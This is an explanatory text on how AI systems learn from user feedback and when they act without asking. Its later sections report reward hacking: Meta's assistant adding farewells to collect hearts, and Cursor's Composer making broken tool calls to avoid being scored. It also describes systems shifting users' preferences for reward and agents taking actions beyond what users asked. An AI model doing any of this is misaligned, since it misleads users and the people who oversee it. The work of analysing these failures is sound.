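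Feedback in logs of real conversations contains both mistakes and bias. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two large collections, WildChat and LMSYS, the second from a website where people compare models. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, complaints and rephrased requests were common and praise was rare. The requests that led to praise were also slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS, many of these requests were jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to break its rules and praises it when it does. Training on more praise of this kind would teach a model to break its rules more reliably.

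Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had criticised, once from scratch and once with the user's complaint in view. They then trained two small models on the rewrites. MT-Bench is a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench consists of longer and more complicated requests from real users. These are the results for WildChat, where higher is better:

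| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on users' complaints improved the model's answers to short questions but worsened its answers to hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in the harder questions, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows their instructions less closely.

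In a September 2026 reply, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is useful but the AI judges used to assess its effect are unreliable. They had two models revise answers that users had complained about in 1,000 real cases, with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller. Yet when only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem, an AI judge comparing the two revisions preferred it 34 per cent of the time for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. The judge tended to reward changes of style.

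The evidence from real conversations is weaker. Another AI checked each answer against the complaint to decide whether the problem was fixed, which favours the revision written with the complaint in view. Its verdicts on these conversations agreed with a human's only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The evidence is better for the errors that Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted themselves, because they knew the right answer. In one example, they changed an instruction to delete inactive accounts so that it said to delete all accounts. Agreement with a human was high for these planted errors, at 0.81, and feedback explaining the fix raised the larger model's success from 86.3 to 95.6 per cent and the smaller model's from 42.7 to 77.9 per cent. Being told only that something was wrong also helped. However, the simulated users noticed every error, and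 a user who overlooked one would not have given this feedback.

Neither experiment settles the question for training, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and didn't retrain a model. They also found that only 47.9 per cent of the complaints applied to everybody who might ask the same question. The others were personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. These personal complaints, about half of the feedback, are noise for a model that serves millions of people but the most useful part for an assistant that serves one person.

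### Following a change without chasing noise

When tastes change, old ratings become misleading, and the step size α determines how fast the system discounts them. With a constant α, the last three ratings carry 1 − (1 − α)³ of the weight in the estimate, which is 87.5 per cent when α is 0.5 and 27.1 per cent when α is 0.1.

Suppose a resident used to rate 22 degrees an 8 and now rates it a 4. At an α of 0.5, the estimate falls to 4.5 after three ratings. At 0.1, it takes 20. The faster learner pays for this when nothing has changed. Say that the resident's ratings scatter around their true opinion with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that two other settings are really worth 6 and 5. The last column shows how often the estimates would put those two in the wrong order, if both kept getting ratings:

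| α | Weight of the last three ratings | Ratings to cover seven-eighths of a change | Typical error when nothing changes | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 3 | 1.2 points | 27% |
| 0.3 | 65.7% | 6 | 0.8 points | 20% |
| 0.1 | 27.1% | 20 | 0.5 points | 6% |

No fixed value of α both smooths out random errors and adapts quickly when tastes change. A system can use a small step most of the time and a larger one when several ratings in a row fall on the same side of the estimate, which random errors rarely cause. This method will still sometimes treat a bad week as a change in taste. Ratings can also fall while tastes stay the same, because people judge a learner against its usual performance, as the trainers of virtual dogs did in the second section.

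For chat assistants, slips look like a bigger problem than drift. Kirk and colleagues had recruited people who had written down how they wanted an AI to behave about two years earlier. When shown their old statements, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences, although the share using such models daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent. People may be inclined to agree with their own words, and 46.8 per cent edited their statement when given the chance, though mostly in small ways. Still, if someone's general wishes last two years but their scores and rankings disagree within the hour, the system needs a small α. Preferences about heating may well change faster, at least with the seasons.

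Some users seem to change only because the system's behaviour has changed. Haddam, Cohen Boulakia and Barth, in *Accelerated Variant of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Light Control*, simulated a person whose reactions depended on past lighting as well as the present level. To save energy, the controller dimmed a lamp at one of several speeds until the user turned it back up. One learning method made a speed more likely in proportion to the reward it had just earned. Another, called the pursuit algorithm, estimated the reward for every speed and always made the speed with the highest estimate more likely. It settled nearly ten times faster, but the runs still lasted a million time steps or more.

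Users with a medium-length memory were the easiest to learn from. A user with a long memory could react differently to the same dimming speed depending on what the controller had done long before. Raising α is the wrong fix, because the user's taste hasn't changed and the same lighting history would produce the same reaction. The system needs to include recent lighting in its state. Haddam and colleagues use no state in their methods and leave that step to later work.

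### Two people, one thermostat

If a system can't distinguish between people who share a home, their different preferences can look like one person's inconsistency. For example, one resident might always turn the heating to 19 degrees and the other always to 22.

A heating system that averages every correction will favour whoever complains more. Suppose one resident likes 19 degrees and the other likes 22. If both correct the heater equally often, the average request is 20.5. If the one who likes 19 makes four of every five corrections, the average is 19.6. Averaging each person's requests first, and then the two averages, restores 20.5, provided the system knows who made each request. But equal weight isn't always fair. One resident may make more corrections because they are fussy, or because they are ill and the cold hurts them, and the system can't tell which from the number of corrections.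 If neither can stand being more than a degree from their favourite temperature, 20.5 suits nobody, and heating two rooms differently would be better than any average.

Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, simulated pairs of people in a home that learned from their adjustments to temperature and humidity. They report that the home became biased towards the person who gave more feedback. In one pair, the learning system reduced the time that person spent on adjustments from 11 time steps to 5 (55 per cent), and the other person's from 6 to 3 (50 per cent). The bias in this example is therefore slight.

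The pairs also tended to time their activities so that both people wanted similar conditions at once, and one person's adjustment helped the other. Nobody had programmed this directly. The simulated people could do it because they were learning too.

### When the system changes the user

Suman and colleagues mainly studied how a home that learns affects a person who is also learning. Each simulated person divided their time between rest, leisure and exercise, and earned rewards for continuing an activity and being comfortable. The home lost a point whenever the person changed a setting. It first learned from an average person, A, and was then paired with three others.

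| Simulated person | Steps spent adjusting, without the system | With it | Person's reward, without | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, average | 21 | 11 | 253 | 260 |
| B, slightly different comfort needs | 13 | 8 | 255 | 256 |
| C, different needs and different rewards | 26 | 36 | 264 | 197 |
| D, similar needs but different rewards | 22 | 26 | 255 | 201 |

With the system running, C began to abandon activities halfway and hop between them, which made C's needs harder to learn and led to more adjustments. D also switched more. (The paper's text says that D did better with the system, but its table shows the opposite.)

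Part of this may come from the formula for C and D, which adds a reward for relief when they leave an activity while uncomfortable. The reward grows with the discomfort, so they can earn more by switching activities often, much like the robot that earned points by taking a cup down and putting it back. The home didn't gain from C's behaviour either, since it lost a point for every extra adjustment. C's behaviour changed while the formula for what C wanted stayed the same, but a system that infers wants from behaviour couldn't distinguish this from a change in what C wanted.

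People's preferences can also change. Suppose a resident rates 20 degrees an 8 and 23 degrees a 6. After a month at 23, they are used to it and rate 23 a 9 and 20 a 4. A system that maximises total ratings can score higher in the long run by keeping the house at 23 until the resident adapts. The resident would be sincerely pleased, but the system would have changed their preference and raised their heating bill.

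*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where a person's preferences can change. It adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The reward for an action depends on θ, and the action can change θ.

In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so the first one gives the system a reward of −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that gives a reward of +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that runs for three or more steps does best by converting him. At the start, Bob would have wanted the system never to show him any, but by the end he would want it never to stop.

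Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement should count. All of them have flaws:

| Judge the system by | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | It pays to turn people into someone easier to please |
| What the person wants at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| What the person wanted at the start | The person can't change their mind, and may end up miserable |
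| What they would have come to want without the system | The system can't help them outgrow those wants |
| What they want at each moment, with any influence on their wants forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their reaction to the next action only | Influence that pays off at once remains |
| One set of wants that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
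| Every set of wants they could come to have, none of which may lose out | Often only doing nothing passes |

Looking only one step ahead, as TAMER does, prevents a system from gradually persuading people, but a video site that works this way will still choose clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the loss of trust comes later. A system that follows the person's original wishes is no safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that kept following that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

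More or better feedback can't settle which version of a person to obey. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order a burger. She means both requests, so doing what she wants requires deciding which wish has authority over the other. That choice can't be made from the numbers alone. Bob's numbers would fit equally well a man who hates exercise until an app gets him into the habit, and most people would be glad of that app.

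*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting preference change instead of judging it. It compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline, and caps both the total difference and the difference that any one step may add. For instance, a heater might be allowed to shift a resident's favourite temperature by a tenth of a degree a week and one degree in total. The baseline is hard to establish because nobody can observe how the same resident's preferences would have developed without the heater. Such caps would also slow down a language tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose users want to change.

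## Deciding when to act without asking

Even a system with a good estimate of what its user wants must still choose, for each possible action, between going ahead, asking first and doing nothing. The choice depends on how certain that estimate is, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much the user minds being asked.

### Act, ask or wait

The standard way to make this choice dates from Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, which described LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the chance that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it filled in an appointment, asked whether it should, or did nothing.

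Take a home system that can switch off the living-room sockets at eleven at night. Write p for the chance that the resident wants this, B for the benefit if they do, C for the harm if they don't, and q for the cost of asking. Doing nothing counts as 0. Then:

value of acting = pB − (1 − p)C

value of asking = pB − q

The second line assumes that the resident answers correctly. Comparing the values gives three thresholds:

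- Acting beats doing nothing when p is above C / (B + C).
- Asking beats doing nothing when pB is above q.
- Acting beats asking when p is above 1 − q/C.

The benefit B doesn't appear in the last threshold, because a resident who wants the sockets off gets it whether the system acts immediately or asks first. The choice between acting and asking therefore depends only on the harm of a mistake and the burden of a question.

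With B = 1, C = 4 and q = 0.2, the system leaves the sockets alone when p is below 0.2, asks between 0.2 and 0.95, and acts above 0.95:

| Chance that the resident wants it | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −3.50 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −1.50 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

A system that couldn't ask would act whenever the probability that the user wants the action was above 0.8. The same rule applies when q, the annoyance of a question, is above 0.8, because asking is then never the best option.

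These values change with the situation. Horvitz says an unwanted window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less on a large screen, where it covers less of their work. Failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for acting. LookOut's users could set the values themselves, or just the thresholds for asking and acting. The program could also do less when it was unsure. If it couldn't find an exact time in the email, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The paper explains the rule well, but it doesn't compare people working with and without LookOut, so it doesn't show how much the rule helps.

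### Suggestions as cheap questions

Cursor, a code editor, applies a version of this rule to code completion. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Each suggestion is a kind of question, since the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or decline it by continuing to type.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trained the model in 2025 to stay quiet more often. In their illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

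0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when p is above 25 per cent. This matches the rule for asking when the benefit is 1 and the penalty for asking is 0.25. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, since it also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

The model never has to output p. A more conventional design uses a separate program to predict acceptance and hides anything with a low score. GitHub Copilot did this in 2022, with a cut-off of 15 per cent, according to Jackson and colleagues. One advantage of a separate score is that engineers can check it against what users did.

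The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the suggestions it stopped making were almost entirely ones that users would have rejected. That is a good result, but the company doesn't explain how it compared the two models, and programmers may accept a suggestion and then delete it.

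The method needs a lot of fresh data, because each update has to use reactions to the current version of the model. Cursor gets over 400 million requests a day and takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the reactions, while the home system gets only one decision a night.

### What ordinary days leave out

The rule works only if p is calibrated. If the system estimates p at 0.97 but the resident wants the sockets off on only 90 per cent of such nights, the system acts and averages 0.5 per night, when asking would have averaged 0.7.

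Even a long record of ordinary nights can give the wrong p for an unusual one. Suppose the resident wanted the sockets off on 196 of the last 200 nights, all of them without visitors. The system puts p at 0.98, which is accurate for those nights. Then a friend sleeps on the sofa with a phone charging, and the true chance that the resident wants the sockets off is perhaps 0.5. If the state doesn't include visitors, the system still uses 0.98 and turns the sockets off, at an expected value of −1.5.

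It also takes a long time to confirm that a high threshold has been met. Even if the resident approves every time, the system needs 59 approvals to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true chance of approval is above 0.95. If the penalty for a mistake were 1,000 instead of 4, the threshold would be 0.9998, and the system would need about 15,000 approvals, which would take 41 years at one per night.

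The harm C is even harder to learn. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 unwanted switch-offs are a nuisance that costs 4, and the other cuts power to a visitor's medical device, which costs 10,000. The true average is:

C = 0.999 × 4 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 14

That raises the threshold for acting from 0.95 to about 0.986. But a system that had made 100 unwanted switch-offs would still have a 90 per cent chance of never having made a serious one. If 3 per cent of its switch-offs are unwanted, it would take nine years to make those 100 mistakes, and throughout that time it would estimate C at 4 and act too readily.

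Designers therefore have to set C themselves for rare, irreversible harm, because feedback will arrive too late. Averaging is also a doubtful way to handle such harm, since enough small conveniences can always outweigh one disaster. The alternative is a fixed rule that the system may never do certain things without asking, whatever it has learned.

### What the system stops seeing

Before the home system took over, the resident switched the sockets off by hand or left them on, and either choice showed what they wanted. Once the system acts alone, it gets feedback only when the resident objects. LookOut, which learned from whether users opened their calendar soon after reading an email, has the same problem. When LookOut opens the calendar itself, nobody can tell whether the user would have done so.

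Suppose the resident starts charging a bicycle battery overnight and now wants the sockets off on only 80 per cent of nights. They object to one in five of the unwanted switch-offs and blame the charger for the others. The system records an objection on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of nights, estimates p at 0.96 and keeps switching the sockets off without asking. Acting is now worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 per night, while asking would be worth 0.6.

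Occasional questions can reveal the change. While p is still 0.97, acting is worth 0.85 and asking is worth 0.77, so each question loses 0.08. Asking on one night in five loses about 0.016 a night on average, which is small compared with the loss of 0.6 it guards against. In 50 nights the system would ask ten questions, and if p had fallen to 0.8, it would have an 89 per cent chance of hearing at least one no. The system has to ask at random times, because if it asks only when it is unsure, it will never check the things it is confidently wrong about.

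The system can also run a trial without asking. It leaves the sockets on for a night and records whether the resident switches them off, which recovers the evidence that automation removed. The Adaptive House did something similar when it occasionally tried a dimmer light. Such trials make sense only where both outcomes are easy to reverse.

An undo button lowers the threshold more directly, by reducing C. If the resident can restore the power with one tap, and C for the whole episode is 0.3, acting beats asking whenever p is above 1 − 0.2/0.3, or about 0.33. Each undo is also a correction, but the resident has to notice the mistake. If they notice only half the time, C is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.15, and the threshold goes back up to 0.91.

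### A winter of unattended heating

Heating suits unattended decisions because a room that is slightly too cold does little harm and the resident can turn the thermostat up. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* tested two controllers in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana with an electric heat pump. Both predicted how the house would warm and cool over the next 24 hours, then chose a thermostat setting every hour. The model predictive controller used a model of the house that engineers had fitted by hand. The reinforcement learning controller began by imitating the existing system, then adjusted its own model and priorities during use.

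| | Residents set the thermostat | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved | | 20% | 22% |
| Energy saved, allowing for indoor temperature | | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| People likely to be dissatisfied | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14% |

The figures in the last row come from a standard comfort formula, using the temperature of the air returning to the heating system. With the thermostat's own reading instead, the figure for reinforcement learning falls to 10 per cent.

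The difference between 22 and 20 per cent means little, because the uncertainty range for reinforcement learning runs from 14 to 30 per cent. The reinforcement learning controller also made part of its saving by keeping the house cooler. On one cold day it held the house at 19 degrees when the residents had scheduled 20. After adjustment for indoor temperature, the hand-fitted controller was clearly better. The two controllers also ran in different winters, 2023 and 2025, and in only one house.

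The residents could report discomfort at any time, and did so three times in 30 days of reinforcement learning. The first report came on the second day, while the controller was still adjusting. The other two came when the house was at 18 degrees, the temperature the residents' schedule specified for that hour, so following their stated preference did not always keep them comfortable.

Learning from ordinary operation caused trouble here as well. The controller's model wrongly predicted that sunshine would cool the house, partly because nobody had varied the heating enough to separate its effect from the sun's. The researchers had avoided such experiments so that the controller could imitate normal behaviour and start safely. Communication failures could also introduce errors into the model, because when a command never reached the thermostat, the log still paired it with the temperatures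 that followed. The researchers recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before learning from it.

Reinforcement learning needed less work to set up in another house, an estimated two days of an engineer's time compared with five. Even two days is too much, because a single day can cost more than $1,000, which is as much as a typical home saves on energy in several years.

### What people say they would tolerate

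Zaidenberg and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people before building their office assistant, to ask about decisions it would make on its own. None were computing experts, and each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer showed slides of an assistant that switched a laptop to its "work" settings, set the user's phone to vibrate and displayed a message about it. The user could ask why, undo the change or choose a different one.

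Interviewees would accept mistakes as long as they knew the assistant was learning, found it useful, and never suffered critical consequences. They wanted the last word, including a "red button" to stop everything, and they wanted the assistant to explain its decisions. They preferred gradual training over one to three weeks to a long set-up. Several worried that they would come to depend on the assistant and be helpless if it broke down.

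The rule requires 59 approvals to reach a threshold of 0.95, but a once-a-day decision produces only 21 in three weeks. To meet both the threshold and the three-week timeframe, an assistant has to start with actions that are easy to undo or use evidence from other users.

The paper reports that 44 per cent of people were interested in the assistant and 13 per cent were won over, though neither figure matches a whole number of people out of 26. None of them had used the assistant in daily life. People who look at slides may be more patient with mistakes than people whose phone has just failed to ring for an important call.

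### Where people let software agents act

By 2026, many programmers were making this choice dozens of times a day. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on their computer, and can ask permission before each step. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

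| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Read without changing anything | 98.1% more willing |
| Work in an isolated environment | 82.2% more willing |
| Access with clear limits | 81.3% more willing |
| Do something that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% less willing |
| Delete files | 69.2% less willing, 23.4% never |
| Use administrator powers | 56.1% never |
| Read sensitive data | 61.7% never |

Most of these answers depend on the possible harm, C. A request that doesn't fit the task is an exception, because it suggests that p is low.

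Usage records show that people let an agent do more without approval as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of the agent's turns among new users to about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although people who trusted the agent less may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

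The company also estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job with 200 actions would contain one or two irreversible actions.

Some systems increase autonomy in steps. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that run scientific computing jobs at one of three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes. At "approve", it edits the user's project files freely but asks before changing anything else. At "autopilot", it acts without confirmation. The middle level is limited partly because an agent that can edit its own configuration could give itself more permissions.

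*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns how often to ask. A small statistical model scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much it could break, and how often the programmer has approved or refused similar ones. Depending on the score, the agent acts silently, acts and lists the change in a summary, or asks. Fixed prohibitions take priority, and no amount of approval removes them. The programmer can also withdraw trust in one area, such as a particular folder, without resetting it elsewhere.

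Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig with invented histories of a cautious and a permissive programmer, on two tasks with 11 proposed changes. A language model judged that the cautious programmer would want to review four of these changes. Hedwig asked about six, including all four. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four. For the permissive programmer, no questions were necessary, but Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

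### When a yes means little

An agent that learns from approvals treats them as evidence of what people want. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead. In their survey, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. The agent would count these careless approvals as reasons to ask less.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, for example by reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting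 and reading private information.

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They then approved 66.8 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that judged every action. Overall, they blocked about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, and the other group blocked about 60 per cent. People may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk by setting some rules, and some may also have wanted the lounge pass. The result calls for some caution because Yan added participants to the rules group after the random assignment had ended, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake.

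Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the product's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary requests, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects, but that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session.

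The rule for asking can allow for this. If users approve a share m of the actions they don't want, then:

value of asking = pB − q − (1 − p)mC

With the earlier values of B, C and q, and m at 0, the system asks whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.95. When m is 0.668, as in Yan's study, that range shrinks to about 0.78 to 0.85. When m is above 0.75, asking is never the best option, and the testers' figure was 0.864. Each unnecessary question does more harm than q accounts for, because it also makes the next answer less reliable.

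Anthropic has replaced most of the questions to the user with an automated check, in which a second program blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. That figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A similar mode in Cursor interrupted the user in only about 7 per cent of chats.

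### Fewer questions, better placed

People answer some questions more carefully than others. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of its requests to run a command but 39 per cent of the plans it presents before starting. Users can compare a plan with what they had in mind, while a single command may mean little to them.

The timing of questions also matters when a task has many steps, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a task has 30 one-minute steps, each with a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, and a check takes half a minute. After a mistake, the agent has to redo every step from that point to the next check, and gets them right the second time. Checks and repeated work add about 16.5 minutes if the agent checks after every step, about 15.6 if it checks only at the end, and about 7.2 if it checks after every five steps.

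Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, extended Horvitz's calculation from a single decision to a sequence. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo the rest. Their model places checks to minimise the expected time for all of this. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54 per cent less time with these checks than with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of the participants preferred them.

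## Training deployed assistants on users' reactions

A company with millions of users can train on feedback that would be far too rare in one household. If one message in a thousand gets a heart, ten million messages provide 10,000 hearts. Meta, Cursor and OpenAI have each described training assistants on the reactions of existing users. Users reacted better to the new versions, but all three companies also ran into reward hacking or something close to it.

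### Hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts partly because new users who gave Meta's assistant more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. Giving hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up. However, people who already like the assistant probably give more hearts and also stay longer, so the comparison doesn't show that training an assistant to collect hearts will keep more users.

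Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages do, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be useless despite being right about 99.9 per cent of the time. So they raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10 per cent, or 100,000 in a million examples.

This changes what the scores mean. It has the same effect as keeping every message with a heart and only one in 111 of the others. Suppose the reward model gives a certain kind of reply a score of 50 per cent. In the training data, there is one such reply without a heart for each one with a heart. In real traffic there are 111, so the true chance of a heart is 1 in 112, or about 0.9 per cent. If the odds are the chance of a heart divided by the chance of no heart, then:

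real odds = odds according to the score / 111

A score of 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1) corresponds to a real chance of about 7.5 per cent. The correction never changes which of two replies scores higher, so the uncorrected scores can still be used to pick the better one. But an engineer who treated a score of 50 per cent as a real probability would overestimate the chance by a factor of more than 50.

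The reward model predicted users' reactions well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes those versions had produced in how often real users gave hearts. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten directly to win hearts, and a score can become less predictive once a system learns to raise it.

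Han and colleagues then trained three new versions, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million messages from users:

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
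| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats messages as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

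Most of the visible change was in tone. The assistant became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so training on its scores did little to reward accuracy. It also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal.

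The farewells arose because people often give a heart as they leave. A message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The user's decision to leave normally leads to both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two go together. Training on its scores therefore produced an assistant that sometimes said goodbye to people who had just said hello. One user who typed gibberish got repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

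The farewells probably account for little of the gain. Even if every extra "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, the rise in farewells from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent of messages would increase hearts by only about 2 per cent. The rest of the gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. It is harder to say whether those count as reward hacking. Some users may really have preferred a more cheerful assistant, although the helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

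The way Meta combined the three rewards may have made the problem worse. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the answers that were being scored for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when an answer is also helpful enough. A farewell would then be rewarded at the end of a conversation but not in reply to a greeting.

### A coding agent updated every five hours

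A heart is weak evidence that an answer was right. Cursor can train its coding agent, Composer, on a more practical signal, which is whether programmers keep the agent's code or get rid of it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if it is not noticeably worse. Speed matters because Composer, like the company's autocomplete model, needs reactions to its current version.

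In a trial with users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent responded 10.3 per cent faster. Cursor doesn't publish the underlying rates or the margins of error. An agent can also raise the share of its edits that users keep without improving, by attempting only easy ones.

Composer started to avoid difficult edits during training in two ways. The agent reads files and runs commands by making "tool calls", which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so Composer began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. It also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

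Both tricks follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, and p is the chance that the user keeps it. Making the edit is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. When p is below 0.5, this is negative, and any move that escapes scoring does better:

| Move | Easy task (p = 0.8) | Hard task (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the edit | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Make a broken tool call, which Cursor discards | 0 | 0 |
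| Ask a question, which has no score | 0 | 0 |
| Make a broken tool call, which counts as a failure | −1 | −1 |

A discarded example can still affect what the model learns. Each failed attempt makes the model less likely to attempt the task next time. The probabilities of all the possible moves must add up to 1, so the broken call, which training never makes less likely, gains probability.

The reward that Jackson and colleagues used to illustrate Cursor's autocomplete model has the same structure, with 0 for showing nothing. This was deliberate, because a programmer loses little when the model doesn't suggest an edit that would probably be wrong. But doing nothing doesn't help a programmer who has asked an agent to fix a bug.

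Cursor fixed the broken calls by counting them as failures. Even a poor attempt then scores higher than a broken call, as the last row of the table shows. The questions were harder to fix because some of them are useful. If every question carried a penalty of 1 point, the agent would never ask, even when the request was ambiguous. With a penalty of 0.2, the agent would attempt the edit whenever 2p − 1 is above −0.2, or p is above 0.4. Cursor noticed that the agent's rate of editing code had fallen steeply and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, but it hasn't published the new formula.

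### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model is trained on real users' reactions, but also harder to hide. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and complain when they don't get it, so each hack produces something like a bug report.

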